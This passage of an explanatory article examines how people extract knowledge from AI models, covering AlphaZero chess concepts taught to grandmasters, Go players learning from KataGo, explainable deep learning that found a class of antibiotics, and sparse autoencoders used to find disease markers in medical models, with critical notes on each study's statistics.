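AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen to the other half of the board, where White's other pieces are to follow. This takes immediate pressure off the black king, and the plan is slow enough that Black has time to respond. Schut and colleagues nevertheless report that no other plan maintains White's advantage. In the optimisation problem, the positions after Qc1 would supply the z⁺ values, and a rejected line, perhaps one starting with the capture, would supply the z⁻ values.

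Schut and colleagues describe the concept only roughly, as dynamic manoeuvres of pieces across the whole board, and they warn that any label oversimplifies it. They extracted a list of numbers and a collection of positions rather than a principle that a chess teacher could write down. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will have to invent new words for such machine concepts. Schut and colleagues instead taught the concept through puzzles, as chess coaches often do.

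### The study with four grandmasters

The preprint names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published scores are anonymous. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In phase 1 they solved four puzzles per concept. In phase 2 they saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. In phase 3 they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the phase 1 positions twice. The team assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random and never told the players which puzzles belonged to the same concept.

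An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's solution. At each stage the players also summarised their thinking in their own words.

| Player | Correct in phase 1 | Correct in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The journal version prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points listed beside it matches 7 of 16. In total, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, scored the same on three and did worse on two.

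The players liked the ideas and called them "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". One described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

### Practice, calculation or a new concept

Unlike the student network experiment, the grandmaster study had no control condition. Practice at this kind of puzzle could therefore explain some of the gain. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to equally difficult positions that had no concept in common. The players might also have noticed in phase 2 that the answer was often a strange-looking move, and looked for such moves in phase 3. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely search for hidden ideas. The student network's results give some reason to worry, since the prototypes improved its play in general as well as on the concept.

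The numbers are also small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too low. If eight gains, three ties and two losses average 0.85, and each is a whole number of puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, rather than seven, and even this treats the concepts as independent, although each player studied several. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions need a larger one.

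*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, questions whether the players lacked the concepts. It discusses a puzzle in which a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn move to h6, and then retreats to e3. The position is the same as the grandmaster's, except that the black pawn is on h6 instead of h7. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six between them. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White stands better after the sacrifice, which would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

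Chess players have long known how to provoke a weakness with a bishop. The grandmaster may have considered the idea but missed the queen sacrifice several moves later, in which case AlphaZero was better at calculation and did not have a concept the grandmaster lacked. This is a strong objection to treating the low scores in phase 1 as evidence of missing knowledge. Calculation is a weaker explanation for the improvement in phase 3, because studying a dozen solutions is unlikely to make a grandmaster calculate much better. The solutions could have shown the players which sacrifices were worth calculating, though, and a chess teacher might reasonably call that learning a concept.

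A player can also match AlphaZero's moves without understanding them. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, asking a person to predict how a machine concept applies to a new board position. The grandmasters never had to do this, and it might have been very hard. Schut and colleagues present the bishop puzzle and another one as examples of the same concept, but concede that it is not clear exactly what the two share. They also compared the concept with ones people have already named, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. A player could solve both puzzles using two separate ideas, without noticing the concept that connects them for AlphaZero.

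Other researchers cannot repeat the extraction on AlphaZero itself, because its code and games are proprietary. But Schut and colleagues have published all the puzzles, so anyone who can recruit enough strong players could rerun the teaching study with a control group.

### Go players learned without an interpretability tool

People can also learn from a superhuman program by watching it play and checking their own games against it. Go programs as strong as AlphaGo became publicly available in 2017, and *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that they are now ubiquitous in serious study. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the effect on more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each position they had KataGo, a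 superhuman Go program, choose its own move, and they scored the professional's move by the formula

quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the professional's move)

with win rates in per cent. If KataGo's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the professional's gives 52, the professional scores 97. The quality of play changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply.

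Players also abandoned familiar openings earlier. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if it creates a sequence of moves that no earlier game in the database contains. Before the superhuman programs arrived, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap.

The players did more than memorise the programs' moves. Quality also rose among the 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and between moves 21 and 50, although about 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence new to the database by move 21. The professionals seem to have learned something general, but the study doesn't identify what.

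Differences in play before and after 2016 could also reflect some unrelated change in professional Go. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that makes this explanation less likely. Go players in the Korean army had no access to the new programs, and their play did not improve significantly, while that of peers with access did.

Chess has not shown the same jump. Bilalić and colleagues analysed over 11.6 million moves from leading players' games between 1985 and 2021. Play improved fairly steadily, but the neural network programs of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players, even though Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero's influence had made him "a very different player in terms of style". The data cannot distinguish between two possible explanations. Top players had been training with strong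 programs of an older kind since the 1990s, so they may have had less left to learn. AlphaZero's ideas may also be difficult to pick up just from watching its moves, which would make a method like Schut and colleagues' more valuable.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the kind of comparison group the grandmaster study lacked, though on a much simpler task. The 1,155 participants chose paths through networks in which each step won or lost points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach steps worth 400 points each. A machine learning program found it in less than five minutes of training, but only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups did.

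The researchers arranged the participants in 30 chains of five generations, and everyone after the first generation watched and copied a player from the previous one. In 15 of the chains, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. In nine of those chains, people were still using the machines' strategy in the final generation. The chains that started with machines scored about 400 points higher than the all-human ones in the second generation, which could learn from the machines directly, and about 230 points higher in the last. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants in these later generations also described the strategy correctly in writing. Like the grandmasters, they had learned from examples alone, but their strategy of accepting a loss now for a larger gain later is much easier to put into words than the reason for moving a queen to c1.

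## Finding a class of antibiotics from a model's reasons

The grandmasters' answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's, so the program was both the source of the ideas and the standard for judging them. Drug researchers can check a prediction independently by adding the compound to a dish of bacteria and seeing whether the bacteria grow. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024), Felix Wong, James Collins and others trained neural networks to predict which compounds stop bacteria from growing. They then worked out which part of a molecule was enough to produce the prediction, and used the results to help choose compounds for laboratory tests.

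The team needed a model because there are far more candidate compounds than anyone can test. *An explainable deep learning platform for molecular discovery* (Wong, Omori and colleagues, 2025), a later guide to the method, cites an estimate of about 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like compounds. Databases of compounds for sale list roughly ten million. The team began by testing 39,312 compounds against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium whose drug-resistant form, MRSA, causes abscesses and sepsis. Only 512, or 1.3 per cent, stopped the bacterium from growing. To find out which compounds were also toxic to human cells, the team tested them on human liver cancer cells, skeletal muscle cells and lung cells. They trained separate networks on each set of results and used them to predict the antibiotic activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 other compounds.

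### How the network reads a molecule

A graph neural network treats a molecule as a set of points joined by lines, where the points are atoms and the lines are chemical bonds. Each atom i starts with a list of numbers, hᵢ, that records facts about it, such as which element it is. The network then updates all the lists in rounds, using each atom's neighbours:

mᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ M(hᵢ(t), hⱼ(t), eᵢⱼ)

hᵢ(t + 1) = U(hᵢ(t), mᵢ(t + 1))

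Here t counts the rounds, j runs over the atoms bonded to atom i, and eᵢⱼ describes the bond between atoms i and j. M computes a "message" from each neighbour, and U combines the sum of the messages with the atom's old list. Training sets the parameters of both functions.

Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is for example a chain of two carbons and an oxygen, C–C–O, when its hydrogen atoms are left out. After one round, the middle carbon's list reflects the oxygen beside it, but the end carbon's list does not. After two rounds, the end carbon's list does too. The number of rounds therefore determines how much of its surroundings each atom's list can describe. The network then combines the lists for all the atoms into a single score, and a higher score means the molecule is more likely to be active. The team used Chemprop, a software package that attaches the messages to bonds instead of atoms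 but otherwise works similarly.

### Cutting a molecule down to its rationale

To find which part of a molecule was responsible for its high score, the team looked for a small piece that the network would still score as active if it were a molecule by itself. They called this piece the rationale. It must be connected, contain no more than a set number of atoms and score above a chosen threshold. This step is a post hoc explanation of the network and does not involve *S. aureus* itself.

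A molecule has too many possible pieces to check them all, so the team used Monte Carlo tree search, the procedure that AlphaZero uses to explore moves. The search starts from the whole molecule, and each "move" deletes a bond or a ring. *Multi-Objective Molecule Generation using Interpretable Substructures* (2020) had already used the idea, with a limit of 20 atoms, to find pieces responsible for different properties and merge them into designs for new molecules. At each step, the version in Chemprop picks the deletion with the highest value of

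(W + c × R) / (1 + N)

R is the network's score for what would be left after the deletion. N is the number of times the search has already tried that deletion, and W is the sum of the final scores from those attempts. The constant c sets the weight of the immediate score relative to the long-term results.

An invented molecule, P, has a ring with a chlorine atom, a short bridge and a long tail. The network gives P a score of 0.60, above the threshold of 0.20.

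| What is left of P | Score |
|---|---|
| Ring, chlorine, bridge and tail | 0.60 |
| Ring, chlorine and bridge | 0.55 |
| Ring and chlorine | 0.12 |
| Ring and bridge | 0.06 |

With c set to 1, deleting the tail has a value of 0.55 before any attempts, which makes it a good first cut. If three attempts from there all ended in pieces that scored zero, its value would fall to 0.55/4, or about 0.14, and the search would turn to other deletions. Here the search can stop after removing the tail, because any further cut in the table takes the score below the threshold. The rationale is the ring with its chlorine and the bridge.

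Suppose a second molecule, Q, has a quite different tail but the same rationale. A ranking by score would list P and Q as separate hits. The shared rationale suggests that they belong to one class, whose members should stop bacteria because they contain the chlorinated ring and bridge. A chemist can test that idea on both molecules, search the database for others with the same core, or change the tail to make the drug safer. Finding the largest piece that P and Q share would be less informative, because it might include atoms that don't affect the score.

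The search is partly random, so similar molecules can produce rationales that differ by an atom or two. To account for this, Wong and colleagues group similar rationales and take the structure they share. The search may find no rationale for some molecules.

The method can be checked on drugs whose active parts chemists already know. For the antibiotic cefmenoxime, the rationale overlapped with the cephalosporin core, which is responsible for the activity of such drugs. For amoxicillin, a later set of networks picked out a piece that overlapped with the β-lactam ring, the active part of the penicillins. These results show that the search can find the right part of a molecule when the answer is known, but they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar molecules, where the networks have fewer similar examples to draw on.

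### From twelve million compounds to two

The team narrowed the predictions down in stages.

| Stage | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Predictions made | 12,076,365 |
| High predicted activity and low predicted toxicity | 3,646 |
| Also unlike known antibiotics and free of undesirable structures | 1,261 |

They computed rationales for 380 of the filtered compounds. In all, they obtained and tested 283 compounds, including 241 with high predicted activity and 30 with low predicted activity for comparison. Wong and colleagues warn that more than half of the compounds a network selects as antibiotics typically fail in the laboratory, citing this study and three others. The compounds that worked were more common in the classes suggested by the rationales.

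Two of them, known as compounds 1 and 2, shared a rationale and looked the most promising. They worked against MRSA and against enterococci resistant to the antibiotic vancomycin, and the bacteria did not readily develop resistance to them. Further experiments suggested how the compounds work. Bacteria keep more protons on one side of their cell membrane than on the other, and use the difference to make ATP, which stores energy for the cell. Wong told MIT News there was "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds destroy this difference in bacteria without substantially damaging human cell membranes.

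Compound 1 also worked in mice, reducing the number of MRSA bacteria roughly tenfold in both a skin infection and a deeper thigh infection that is difficult to treat. It would still need much more testing before it could become a medicine. Wong and Collins (2023) note in *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* that one open question was how well such compounds work in the presence of blood serum proteins. A drug that sticks to those proteins may never reach the bacteria.

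### What the rationale added to the prediction

The laboratory results are good evidence that compounds 1 and 2 are antibiotics, but weaker evidence that the rationales were needed to find them. Both compounds scored well before anyone computed a rationale, so a list based on prediction alone would have included them. The laboratory had already screened 39,312 compounds, so in principle it could also have tested all 1,261 that passed the filters, if it could have afforded to buy them. Collins's group found the antibiotic candidate halicin in 2020 with the same kind of network and no rationales.

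The rationales may still have improved the choice of what to test, since working compounds were more common in the classes they suggested. But a rationale has to score above the threshold by itself, so the molecules that have one may just be those with the strongest predictions. The study's results do not show which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by comparing how often molecules with equal scores work with and without a shared rationale. The microbiologist Lynn Silver, commenting alongside Wong and Collins's summary, thought the system might well improve the odds of finding new classes "compared with random screening", which is much easier to outperform than selection by score alone.

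A fair test would also need a group of molecules chosen by ordinary chemical similarity. Compounds 1 and 2 look very much alike. Compound 1 has three chlorine atoms, and compound 2 has two chlorines and a bromine. A chemist would probably have put them in the same class without a network, and such similar molecules are a weak test of how far the class extends. Wong and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether their search gives meaningfully different results from Shapley values, the more common method.

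*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review, makes a stronger claim for the method, calling it a significant advance on the discovery of halicin, which "lacked a mechanistic explanation". But a rationale isn't a mechanistic explanation either, because it identifies a part of the molecule and doesn't show what that part does to a bacterium. Wong and Collins describe their models as "mechanism agnostic". The team learned about the proton gradient from experiments on bacteria, as researchers had with halicin. MIT News reports that halicin appears to work in a similar way.

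### Testing the reason as well as the compound

A compound can work even if the model's explanation for it is wrong. In the invented example, P might kill bacteria because of its tail, while the network might have given it a high score because chlorinated rings happened to be common among the active compounds in the training data. Testing P would confirm the prediction without revealing the mistake. Testing Q would help because it has the same core but a different tail. The most direct test is to make a version of P without the chlorine and see whether it still kills bacteria.

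*Explainable artificial intelligence for molecular design in pharmaceutical research* (Lamens and Bajorath, 2026) gives a general reason why such experiments are necessary. Explanations of molecular predictions often have no ground truth, and they change with the method used to produce them. In one example, two ways of estimating Shapley values disagreed about whether a particular ring in a molecule supported or counted against the correct prediction. Comparing methods can expose such disagreements, but Lamens and Bajorath say that researchers typically need to follow up in the laboratory to establish that a chemical feature causes the activity.

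They recommend explanations that lead directly to an experiment. One example is a counterfactual, a molecule very similar to the original for which the model makes a different prediction. In one case, replacing a single group of atoms in a drug-like molecule changed which protein the model predicted it would block. A chemist could make both molecules and test whether the change has that effect. Another method, MolAnchor, breaks molecules into chemically sensible fragments and searches for rules of the form "if this fragment is present, the model predicts activity". When its developers applied it to compounds that block particular enzymes, experimental data supported a causal role for some of the fragments it identified.

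Lamens and Bajorath also describe a model that made correct predictions for the wrong reasons. Given a protein's sequence, it had to propose compounds that would bind to the protein, and it reproduced known binding compounds for proteins left out of its final training. Researchers then scrambled parts of the sequences. The model still worked as long as about 50 to 60 per cent of a sequence remained, whichever parts those were. It was relying on overall similarity to proteins and compounds in its training data and had not learned which parts of a protein matter for binding. The researchers discovered this by systematically changing the inputs, without using an interpretability method.

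### The method and the compounds since 2024

The rationale search is now built into Chemprop, which makes it easier to use. Wong and colleagues' guide covers the whole process, from screening compounds to testing the predictions. The process can take as little as one to two weeks and requires no coding. In their worked example, which is much smaller than the original study, they trained networks on 2,335 compounds, 151 of them active, and made predictions for 100,000 others. This produced 383 hits, 182 of them structurally new. In *AdaptMol* (2025), other researchers apply a similar search, again limited to 20 atoms, to a different model that also reads molecules as strings of text.

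Compounds 1 and 2 have made less visible progress, with no public sign that either had entered a clinical trial by late 2026. Phare Bio, which Collins co-founded to develop antibiotics, announced in June 2025 that it and Collins's laboratory had discovered three new classes and that it was advancing candidates "toward preclinical development", the stage before human trials. It did not name the candidates. MTEC's profile of the organisation, *Phare Bio*, lists its targets as *Acinetobacter baumannii*, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. All three are Gram-negative bacteria, which have an extra outer membrane, whereas compounds 1 and 2 act on Gram-positive bacteria such as *S. aureus*.

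Much of the group's newer work uses generative models, which design molecules instead of choosing them from a catalogue. Collins Lab's *Harnessing AI to discover & design novel antibiotics* lists two designed compounds published in 2025, NG1 against gonorrhoea and DN1 against MRSA, both of which worked in animals. The US health research agency ARPA-H is providing up to $27 million for a project led by Phare Bio. Collins told MIT News in *Using AI to accelerate the discovery and design of therapeutic drugs* that the project aims to design 15 new antibiotics and develop them as preclinical candidates. The laboratory also still screens readily available chemicals, and in 2026 it reported finding one that works against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and identifying the enzyme it blocks.

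## Finding disease markers inside medical models

Wong and colleagues explained a prediction by pointing to a connected piece of the input molecule. That is harder with a CT scan (a three-dimensional X-ray image) or the millions of DNA fragments in a tube of blood, because each part of the input may matter only a little. Some researchers have therefore turned to the embedding, the list of numbers a network uses to represent an input internally. Medical foundation models learn from large collections of scans, records or DNA before anyone applies them to a particular disease. Their embeddings often help to predict diseases they were not trained to predict, so the embeddings may contain disease markers (measurable signs of illness or future risk) that doctors do not know about.

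Two studies from 2026 tried to extract disease markers from medical models. The interpretability company Goodfire examined a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood. A Stanford-led team built a system called Glyph and applied it to the scans, radiology reports and laboratory results of 41,628 patients.

### Splitting an embedding into concepts

A single number in an embedding rarely means anything by itself, because the network uses it for several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, the tool Colin and colleagues used on vision models, searches for meaningful combinations of numbers. It learns a long list of possible concepts, each a direction in embedding space, and describes each embedding using only a few of them.

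1. An embedding x goes in.
2. An encoder gives every concept a score: a = xW₁ + b₁.
3. Most of the scores become zero. The concepts that keep a score are the active ones.
4. A decoder multiplies each active concept's direction by its score and adds up the results to rebuild the embedding: x̂ = aW₂ + b₂.

Training adjusts the numbers in W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the original embedding and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of the absolute scores, which penalises the autoencoder for using many concepts, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is.

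Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the autoencoder has three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the embedding (3, 4.1), the scores are 3, 4.1 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.1 = 5.08. The third concept alone rebuilds the embedding as (3.05, 4.06), with an error of about 0.004. The first two together rebuild it perfectly. But with λ at 0.01, the total loss is 0.054 for the single concept and 0.071 for the pair, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the single concept. If the embeddings that activate this concept come mostly from people with scarred livers, an analyst can name it "scarring of the liver".

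Goodfire and the Glyph team both used a variant of the sparse autoencoder that controls sparsity directly. It keeps a fixed number of the highest scores, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty from the loss. In *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the embedding of a CT scan has 2,048 numbers, and the autoencoder has 8,192 concepts, of which at most 40 can be active for any one scan. Ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to break broad concepts into many narrow ones. To keep the early concepts broad, the team required the first 128 to rebuild the embedding as well as they could without the others, then the first 512, the first 2,048 and finally all 8,192.

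*CADENCE* (2026) applies the method to heart traces, and Kendiukhov's *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applies it to models of gene activity in single cells.

A probe is a narrower method that tests whether an embedding contains one particular piece of information. It is a simple classifier that predicts a known property from embeddings, such as the length of the DNA fragment behind each one. If the probe works on new embeddings, they contain the information, but the model may not use it. For example, an embedding might show which hospital a scan came from, even though the part of the model that predicts disease doesn't use this information.

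Gradient attribution estimates which concepts do affect the output. The gradient ∂y/∂aᵢ is the rate at which the output y changes as the activation aᵢ of concept i changes, and a common version of the method multiplies the two:

attribution of concept i = aᵢ × ∂y/∂aᵢ

If a concept has an activation of 3 and the output rises by 0.2 for each extra unit of activation, its attribution is 0.6. That is roughly how far the output would fall if someone removed the concept. The estimate can be wrong because the rate may change as the activation drops from 3 to 0.

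### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

Dying cells release pieces of DNA into the blood. Some of the DNA carries methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. The pattern of tags differs between cell types, so a blood sample gives some information about cells that have died elsewhere in the body, including the brain. The lengths of the pieces are informative too. Inside a cell, DNA winds around spools of protein. Each spool holds 147 base pairs (letters of DNA), or 167 with the short link to the next spool, and fragments in blood are typically about 167 base pairs long.

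The neuroscience company Prima Mente trained its model Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing one letter of DNA or one methyl group. The largest version has 7 billion parameters. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, the 2025 preprint that introduced the model, reported high accuracy in detecting Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. For Alzheimer's, Prima Mente trained a further network on blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. This network combines the embeddings of a person's DNA fragments into one embedding for each region of the genome, then combines those into a single embedding for the person.

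Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026 with Prima Mente, describes how the two companies examined the model's internals. Probes on its last layer recovered each fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately. The team then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradient attribution to find the concepts behind the diagnosis. Nine concepts accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. This surprised the team, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation and not to fragment length.

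Goodfire also plotted the fragment embeddings in three dimensions, where they formed a U-shaped curve running from short fragments to long ones. The team took bends in the curve to indicate which lengths the model represents most precisely. Its account of these bends is inconsistent. In one passage the curve bends least at about 167 base pairs, and in another its curvature peaks at 147 and 167. Both lengths were already familiar to biologists, who could have chosen similar cut-offs without the model.

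The team then tested whether fragment length could detect Alzheimer's without Pleiades. They chose seven measures of length, such as the mean, the median and the share of fragments shorter than the stretch of DNA around one spool. They calculated each measure in 354 regions of the genome where methylation differs between four relevant cell types, which gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidate features. To reduce the effect of differences in how laboratories handled the samples, they replaced each value with its rank among the same person's 354 regions.

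With 81 people and 2,478 features, some features will separate patients from healthy people by luck. The team therefore repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the training group and kept only the eleven features that were selected at least 90 times. Features measuring the share of very short fragments appeared among the eleven more often than chance would suggest, which fits the idea that disease changes how DNA breaks up.

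A logistic regression on these 11 features is a transparent model, much like the Cox model of falls that Yan and Tsaftaris redesigned with the help of a black box. Goodfire tested the regression on 25 people from a separate cohort called OPTIMA. It also ran the same selection procedure on two kinds of feature that earlier studies had proposed: methylation, and estimates, made from methylation, of how much of the DNA came from each cell type.

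| Features in the classifier | AUROC on 25 new people | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

*BioByte 146*, from the newsletter Decoding Bio, reports an AUROC of about 0.82 for the full Pleiades model using the DNA alone. The readable classifiers therefore seem to perform nearly as well as the black-box model, although the comparison is rough because it includes so few people.

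### How much 25 people can show

The interval for fragment length runs from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's and 13 did not, each ill person would appear in 13 of the 156 pairs of one ill and one healthy person. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom could then lower the AUROC by 0.08. The fragment-length interval also overlaps considerably with the one for methylation. Since both classifiers scored the same people, a direct test of the difference would be more informative than separate intervals, but Goodfire does not report one. Because 0.84 is the best of six scores on the same small test set, it is probably a little too high.

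The design still has strengths. The OPTIMA group differed from the training group in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis, and its samples may have been handled and sequenced differently. A classifier that had learned only patterns specific to the Oxford samples would probably have failed on it, as the methylation classifier did. The test also does not depend on whether the sparse autoencoder described Pleiades correctly. If the autoencoder had been misleading, fragment length would probably have failed on the new people too.

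Goodfire also ran its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62), no better than guessing. Goodfire suggests the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's and not common to all diseases that destroy brain cells. A specific signal would help distinguish the two diseases. But a classifier that had learned a quirk of the Alzheimer's data would also fail on Parkinson's, so the result supports Goodfire's interpretation only if fragment length does detect Alzheimer's.

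It is less clear how much the interpretability work contributed. Cancer researchers already use the lengths of DNA fragments in blood for early detection, and someone familiar with this work could have tried the same features on Alzheimer's without examining the inside of Pleiades. Goodfire itself makes the fairly modest claim that interpretability is a way of deciding which of many possible hypotheses to test first. It acknowledges that fragment length may track the disease itself or only correlate with a confounder, and that experiments would have to establish a biological mechanism.

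Goodfire markets the result more boldly. Its funding announcement, *our series b*, calls it "the first major finding in the natural sciences" and presents it as a successor to the AlphaZero chess study, which a Goodfire co-founder co-wrote. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and SiliconANGLE (2026) lists Prima Mente among its first customers. Goodfire's website also features the project as a customer story about moving towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Both companies therefore gain if people believe the finding, which makes an independent test more important.

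In January 2026 Goodfire wrote that validation in larger cohorts was under way, but no results had appeared by early December. The abstract of *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a 2026 conference paper on Pleiades, summarises the model's performance on other tasks but mentions no Alzheimer's result. The trade magazine GEN reports that Prima Mente is using the model in a clinical study called SANDBOX at 15 sites in the UK, which could eventually supply the missing results. GEN also reports that the model has an 89 per cent success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97 per cent when combined with protein markers. Those figures describe the whole model, so they provide little evidence about fragment length.

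Blood tests based on proteins are much further along. In July 2026, the Alzheimer's Association reported interim results from a study of one such test in 1,310 patients. *FDA approves first Alzheimer's blood test for Americans as young as 40* (Thompson, 2026) reports that in August the FDA cleared PrecivityAD2, which measures amyloid and tau proteins, for people aged 40 or over with cognitive symptoms. A test of fragment length would have to offer something these tests don't.

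### Testing 604,185 possible associations

Holland and colleagues started from the concepts and searched for any disease they might predict, whereas Goodfire had started from one disease and looked for what a model used to detect it. Their main dataset contained 20,391 abdominal CT scans with the radiologists' written findings, and about 1.6 million laboratory values, from 14,652 patients scanned at Stanford's main hospital between 2012 and 2018. The team used a separate foundation model for each kind of data and trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's embeddings. This produced 343 concepts from the scans, 3,315 from the reports and 627 from the laboratory values, or 4,285 in all.

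The outcomes were diagnoses that first appeared in a patient's records between one and four years after the scan. From 1,278 candidates, the team chose the 150 that the embeddings predicted best and removed nine that were not really diseases, leaving 141. For each concept and outcome they fitted the model

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βc

where p is the probability of the diagnosis and c is the concept's activation in standard deviations. The odds ratio, e^β, is the factor by which the odds of the diagnosis rise with each extra standard deviation. A report concept for cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) had an odds ratio of 2.45 for later liver cancer. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 2 per cent, one extra standard deviation would raise it to about 4.8 per cent.

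Testing every concept against every outcome meant 4,285 × 141 = 604,185 tests. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. By that standard, about 30,000 of these tests would look significant even if no concept predicted anything. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests:

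0.05 / 604,185 ≈ 0.0000000828

This keeps the chance of even one false positive across the whole search below 5 per cent, provided that each test's calculation is sound. Of the 604,185 associations, 4,463 passed and had an odds ratio above 1. They involved 397 concepts. Scans accounted for 2,251 of the associations, laboratory values for 1,354 and reports for 858, although more than three-quarters of the concepts came from reports.

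The calculation is not entirely sound, because Holland and colleagues treated every scan as an independent observation, although some patients had several. Two scans of one person with a failing liver provide less evidence than scans of two people, so the associations are less significant than reported. Many are strong enough that this doesn't matter, but some near the threshold might not have passed under a correct calculation.

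The team then froze the autoencoders and repeated the tests on three held-out cohorts, this time using the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the m results from smallest p-value to largest, finds the last one whose p-value is at most 0.05 × rank / m, and accepts every result up to and including that one. On average, no more than 5 per cent of the accepted results should be false. An association counted as reproduced if it passed and still had an odds ratio above 1.

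| Held-out cohort | Patients | Associations tested | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other patients at the same hospital | 3,667 | 4,463 | 3,095 (69.3%) |
| A community hospital | 17,224 | 4,463 | 3,314 (74.3%) |
| Mayo Clinic, in another state | 6,085 | 3,109 | 1,701 (54.7%) |

The share was higher at the community hospital than at the original, probably because a larger group makes weak associations easier to detect. An association that failed in the smallest cohort may therefore still be real. The Mayo Clinic test left out the laboratory concepts because fewer than a third of its patients had any laboratory result on record. Repeat scans also matter most in the Mayo Clinic cohort, which has 14,199 scans from 6,085 patients.

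Differences in record-keeping can also prevent an association from reproducing. A report concept for cancer that has spread had 32 significant associations, of which 25 reproduced at the original hospital and 26 at the community hospital. None reproduced at the Mayo Clinic, and Holland and colleagues suspect this is because its doctors record diagnoses differently.

### Giving the concepts names

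A sparse autoencoder doesn't name the concepts it finds, and a label like "concept 76" is of little use to doctors. Holland and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro compare 20 cases in which a concept was highly active with 20 in which it was inactive, and describe in one sentence what set the first group apart. To check the description, they gave Gemini 40 new cases in random order and asked it to sort them into the two groups using only that sentence. They counted a concept as interpretable if Gemini sorted at least 75 per cent of the cases correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

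At the original hospital, 88.6 per cent of the report concepts passed, but only 52.5 per cent of the scan concepts did. The language model judged the scans by their written reports, so it could not describe anything that radiologists had left out. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein structure model, argues more generally that tests of this kind mix up how meaningful a concept is with how well a language model can write about it.

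In one failure, the language model found no reliable description of a scan concept called I76, which predicted later sepsis and bacterial pneumonia. Radiologists looked at the scans and saw that the concept was active in patients with badly swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel. People could easily understand it once they saw the pictures.

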